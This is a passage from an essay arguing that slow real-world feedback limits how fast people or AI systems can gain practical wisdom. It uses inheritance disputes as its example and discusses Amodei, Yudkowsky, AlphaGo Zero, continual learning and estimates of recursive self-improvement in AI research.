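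But a thousand mediators could see all the families in a week and would then have to wait only for the outcomes. Larger differences also take far fewer cases to detect. If waiting a year succeeded 75 per cent of the time, 55 families for each option would be enough. Amodei similarly argues that many drug trials are slow because the drugs barely work. The average cancer drug, for example, extends life by a few months. The mRNA vaccines for COVID worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months.

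Adding more mediators does not speed up learning when each lesson depends on the last. Suppose a mediator learns that siblings who share a house tend to fall out again within ten years. She has to learn this before she can ask why and think of a different arrangement, and then she must wait another ten years to see how it turns out. Five such lessons take fifty years of waiting, even if a million copies of her share the work. If she also spent a year thinking before each trial, infinitely fast thought would cut the total from 55 years to 50.

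She could shorten the sequence by planning ahead. If each of the five lessons is a choice between two options, there are 2⁵, or 32, possible combinations, and mediators could try all of them at once with different families. With 1,560 families for each combination, this would take about 50,000 families and ten years. It works only if she can list the options beforehand, and in a family quarrel, the best idea in the third round may not occur to anyone until the second round has failed.

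Another shortcut is to find an early sign of the final outcome. If siblings who spend the next Christmas together are usually still speaking ten years later, a mediator could learn something from each case within a year. Amodei hopes for a similar sign in ageing research, a biological marker that would quickly show whether a treatment slows ageing. Unless old records can show that the sign works, somebody has to follow people for the full ten years at least once to check. The sign may also stop predicting the outcome once people aim for it, since two siblings might spend Christmas together only because their mediator told them to. Amodei concedes that we might double the human lifespan within his 5 to 10 years and not yet know it.

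### Experience that others have already had

The argument from feedback requires somebody to wait for the outcome, but not necessarily the learner. A student today can learn how a settlement from 1990 turned out without waiting. Court files, letters, biographies and long-running studies already contain a great deal of this feedback.

Thinking speed is an advantage here. Suppose there are 100,000 detailed, 20-page accounts of inheritance quarrels. A person who took half an hour over each and read eight hours a day would need about 17 years to read them all. Amodei notes that AI systems can read a page in a couple of seconds, so one system could finish in less than seven weeks, and a thousand copies sharing the work could finish in a little over an hour. An AI system might also notice connections between accounts that no single person would have read together, like the one biologists missed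 for 25 years with CRISPR.

Written records have gaps. Families who settle quietly leave no court file, so a reader may conclude that family quarrels end worse than they usually do. People's tone of voice rarely gets written down. Customs also change, so advice that worked when one child usually stayed at home to nurse a parent may not work now. Some situations are too new to have any record. For example, nobody can know how people who now ask language models about their marriages will fare over ten years, because models that can discuss a marriage sensibly are less than ten years old.

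Copies of an AI system could also pool their experience. Suppose 10 million people use the same AI adviser, and one in a thousand of them has an inheritance quarrel each year. The adviser would see 10,000 such quarrels annually and reach the 3,120 needed for the comparison in under four months. The mediator who sees four families a week would need almost 16 years.

Pooling experience does not correct for missing feedback. If a thousand advisers each heard back from only ten of their 40 clients and then shared their notes, each would have 10,000 replies to learn from instead of ten. They would know precisely how satisfied the clients who reply are, but they still would not know how satisfied the other 30,000 are.

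Copies that always agree also give the system little to compare. If every copy recommends waiting a year to sell, the pool will contain few immediate sales. To learn which is better, the system would have to deliberately give similar families different advice. Doctors do this with treatments in clinical trials, with the patients' consent, and some families might agree to it. But a sister who wants to stay in her dead mother's house probably won't agree to have that decided at random.

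### Learning more from less

The estimate of 3,120 families assumes that the learner records only whether each quarrel ended. A more capable mind might learn much more from each family. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, makes the general case in his short story *That Alien Message* (Read the Sequences). In it, people have an average IQ of 140, and stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit a second. After about a month and a half, people have received some four million bits. They spend the next ten years analysing them, and one of their theories holds up when a second message arrives. From further messages they work out much of the physics of the senders' universe, while the senders, who think far more slowly, suspect nothing.

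Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He accepts that the amount of data limits what anyone can learn from it, since one bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. At that rate, twenty perfectly chosen and reliable yes-or-no answers would pick out one possibility from about a million. But he thinks people are so far from the limit that it hardly matters.

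He is right that people waste most of what they see, but his story also shows why they need feedback. After years of work on the first message, the story's brilliant scientists still have two leading theories, one about a five-dimensional space and one about a grid of cells that change by fixed rules. They cannot decide between them by thinking more. A second message arrives ten years later, and its first 128 bits, which take about two minutes to receive, settle the question. The scientists' earlier thinking had prepared people to learn a great deal from those two minutes of evidence, but they still had to wait ten years for it.

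The same division of labour applies to Yudkowsky's example of the falling apple. A mind might think of general relativity after seeing three webcam frames of the apple, but the theory's predictions for the fall differ from Newton's by roughly one part in a billion, far too little for a webcam to detect. Yudkowsky claims only that the mind would be considering relativity. A wise adviser has to consider the right answer and also know when to rely on it.

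How much experience intelligence can replace depends on how much information each case contains. Suppose someone wants to know whether a kind of settlement succeeds 50 or 55 per cent of the time, and sees only whether each one succeeded. Even a perfect reasoner will typically need about 140 cases to double the odds in favour of the right answer. Better reasoning cannot reduce that number, because almost all of the variation is chance.

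A mind that sees more of each case can learn from fewer cases. From a full record of a quarrel, it might learn that the sister grew angry when her brother mentioned rent and calmed down when he thanked her. If facts like these explained half of the variation in how quarrels end, a comparison that accounted for them would need roughly half as many families. A clever observer might also distinguish between kinds of quarrel. If waiting a year works very well for siblings who are still grieving and badly for those who need money, the overall difference of five points is an average of two large, opposite differences, and large differences take far fewer cases to detect.

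Physics is unusually favourable to Yudkowsky's argument because a few short equations cover a huge range of events. As he says, the physics of our universe is not that complicated in an absolute sense. Nobody has found equations like that for families, and there may be none. In that case, a mind would have to learn many separate regularities about families, each from its own cases.

Intelligence also helps in choosing what to find out. Amodei expects AI to design better experiments and learn more from a first round, so that the next can focus on the key questions. The veteran did something similar when he asked the sister what their mother had promised. He learned more from her answer than he could have from another hundred cases, and it took five minutes. In everyday life, this is probably the most important reply to the argument that experience limits how fast wisdom can grow, since people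 often know less than they could because they haven't asked.

### Practice in a simulated world

A mind could avoid waiting altogether by practising in a simulation that runs faster than the world. DeepMind reported in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero, starting with only the rules of Go and random moves, had played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to do the same. AlphaGo Zero then won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Another DeepMind program, AlphaZero, overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training.

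AlphaGo Zero learned from far more feedback than any human player receives, but it showed that gaining experience doesn't have to take years. A computer can run a whole game of Go in seconds, and the simulation leaves nothing out, because Go consists entirely of its rules. The final score is also certain, so the program always found out who had won.

Mathematics has some of the same advantages. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and produced about 100 million more by practising with a program that checks whether each step is valid. Flight simulators work for a different reason. Engineers know the laws of flight well and have tested the simulators against real aircraft, so a pilot can practise handling an engine failure she may never face.

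Nobody has written down the rules of a family quarrel, so a simulator of one would be based on its designers' theory of how families behave. Anyone who practised in it would learn the theory's mistakes along with its truths. Suppose the designers assumed that people who argue about money mainly want money. A newcomer could practise on a million simulated quarrels and become very good at dividing estates. She would then make a carefully calculated offer to a real sister and not understand why it made her furious.

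Small errors also compound. If a simulator predicted each person's next reaction correctly nine times out of ten, and the errors were independent, it would get a series of five reactions right only 59 per cent of the time, and real quarrels contain hundreds. The designers would also have to decide what counts as winning. A program might learn to produce settlements that nobody challenges in court, including some that the sister accepts because she is too tired to object.

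Kelly's point about checking simulations at the pace of the real world applies here, but it is less decisive than he suggests. Checking a simulator of family quarrels against ten-year outcomes might take ten years, or less if good records exist. Mediators could then use it to try thousands of arrangements in an afternoon. But the most interesting results would concern arrangements that no family has tried, and the simulator would have the least evidence for those.

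Partial simulations may still be useful. A newcomer could practise with a language model that plays the angry sister, and would probably get better at staying calm and asking questions, because she would see the effect of each remark immediately. She could also learn how much to trust her own confidence by answering thousands of questions with known answers. That habit might not carry over to advising families, since skills often fail to transfer between domains.

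### AI systems that learn as they go

David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions. They think AI is leaving an "era of human data", in which language models learned from what people had written. They expect new agents to gain superhuman abilities mainly from their own experience. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports that Sutton showed a video of a baby crawling and examining his toys, and argued that AI needs this kind of data, which keeps changing as the learner acts.

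Silver and Sutton therefore accept the first premise of the argument from feedback and draw an optimistic conclusion. Their agents would act in the world over long periods and learn from measurable results, such as a user's heart rate and sleep or a student's exam marks. This could let AI discover things that no person has written down, which a system that only imitates people is unlikely to do.

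Their case is strongest where results come quickly. An agent can learn within weeks whether a new routine improves someone's sleep. To learn whether the routine prevents heart attacks, it has to wait decades or rely on an early sign such as heart rate, which may be misleading. Wisdom about a marriage or an estranged sister is even harder to learn this way, because there is no agreed measurement to use as the reward. The success of self-play in Go is therefore weak evidence about how quickly an agent could become a wise adviser.

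Experience is also useless to a system that can't retain it, as GPT-5 could not. This ability, called continual learning, is hard to achieve partly because training a network on something new can overwrite what it learned before. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Amodei said the problem might be less difficult than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

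Kelly now puts more weight on this gap than on slow experiments. In 2026 he wrote on The Technium that AI agents had not replaced human workers largely because the agents never learn from their mistakes, while even a less intelligent worker gets better each day. "Never" is too strong, since a model can use a correction within a conversation or keep notes on it, and a company can train the next version on it. But these are poor substitutes for what an apprentice learns in a month. A model that keeps notes on each family it advises may remember what happened and still be no quicker to notice a warning sign in the next family.

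The debate over continual learning concerns whether a system can keep a lesson once feedback arrives. Even a perfect solution would not shorten the wait for feedback. Amodei writes in a footnote that the outside world will limit both learning within a conversation and ordinary training. An AI that learned continually would waste less of its experience and need fewer cases, but the five lessons in the example would still take fifty years.

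### Feedback in AI research

AI research might seem to escape the argument altogether. Its feedback often arrives within hours or days, and success can make the learner itself more capable. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model this as a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps to find better algorithms. In its simplest form, the strength of the loop is a product of three numbers:

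strength = return to research × gain in research effort from more capable AI × gain in capability from better algorithms

If the strength is greater than 1, progress keeps speeding up even without more researchers or computing power. If it is less than 1, the extra speed fades unless something else, such as growing investment, keeps it going.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, and estimate the last number at 6.5. For the loop to sustain itself, each additional point would then have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent (1 ÷ 6.5).

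To see how close AI companies are, they compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded, which gives the loop a strength of roughly 0.56.

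Even this is probably too high, since the fourfold gain is the engineers' own estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely overstated. But an average over the whole period can hide a recent rise, and they believe the gain from each point is increasing. In a METR (2026) note, two of the paper's authors call the calculation very loose and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will look closer to a straight line, because each additional agent brings more repetition and waste. That is plausible, but nobody has good measurements of how much waste to expect.

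AI researchers also have to wait for outcomes, because they test their ideas in experiments that take time and chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10 per cent on training the final versions of its models. If AI produces ideas faster than the chips can test them, additional ideas won't help. They also describe a similar case in which training requires two processes and AI improves only one. However cheap that process becomes, the cost of the other remains, as Amdahl's law predicts.

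They also distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter in most other work. The loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could therefore improve rapidly at coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but slowly at tasks such as advising a family, where checking is hard and data is scarce. Some research judgement does seem to be improving, however. In a comparison by Anthropic that the paper cites, an AI model made better decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the models of 2025. Those decisions were about AI research, where researchers can usually find out fairly soon which choice was better.

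A fast loop could still help wisdom indirectly. Cunningham and colleagues mention that a narrow system might discover algorithms that learn from far fewer examples and keep learning while people use them. An AI with such algorithms might learn from 50 quarrels what today's systems would need thousands to learn. It could also find better early signs and design better simulators. But learning how a new kind of settlement turns out after ten years would still require somebody to live with one for ten years.

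Faster AI research could also make it harder for people to become wise about AI. Suppose it takes three years to see how an AI tutor affects the children who use it, and the company replaces the tutor every six months. By the time parents know how the first version affected their children, their younger children will be using the seventh. Some of the lessons will carry over, but the parents won't know which ones. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Governments could speed up their meetings and votes, but they would still have to wait three years to learn how the tutor affected children, and by then the company would have replaced it unless they had persuaded the company to keep that version in use.
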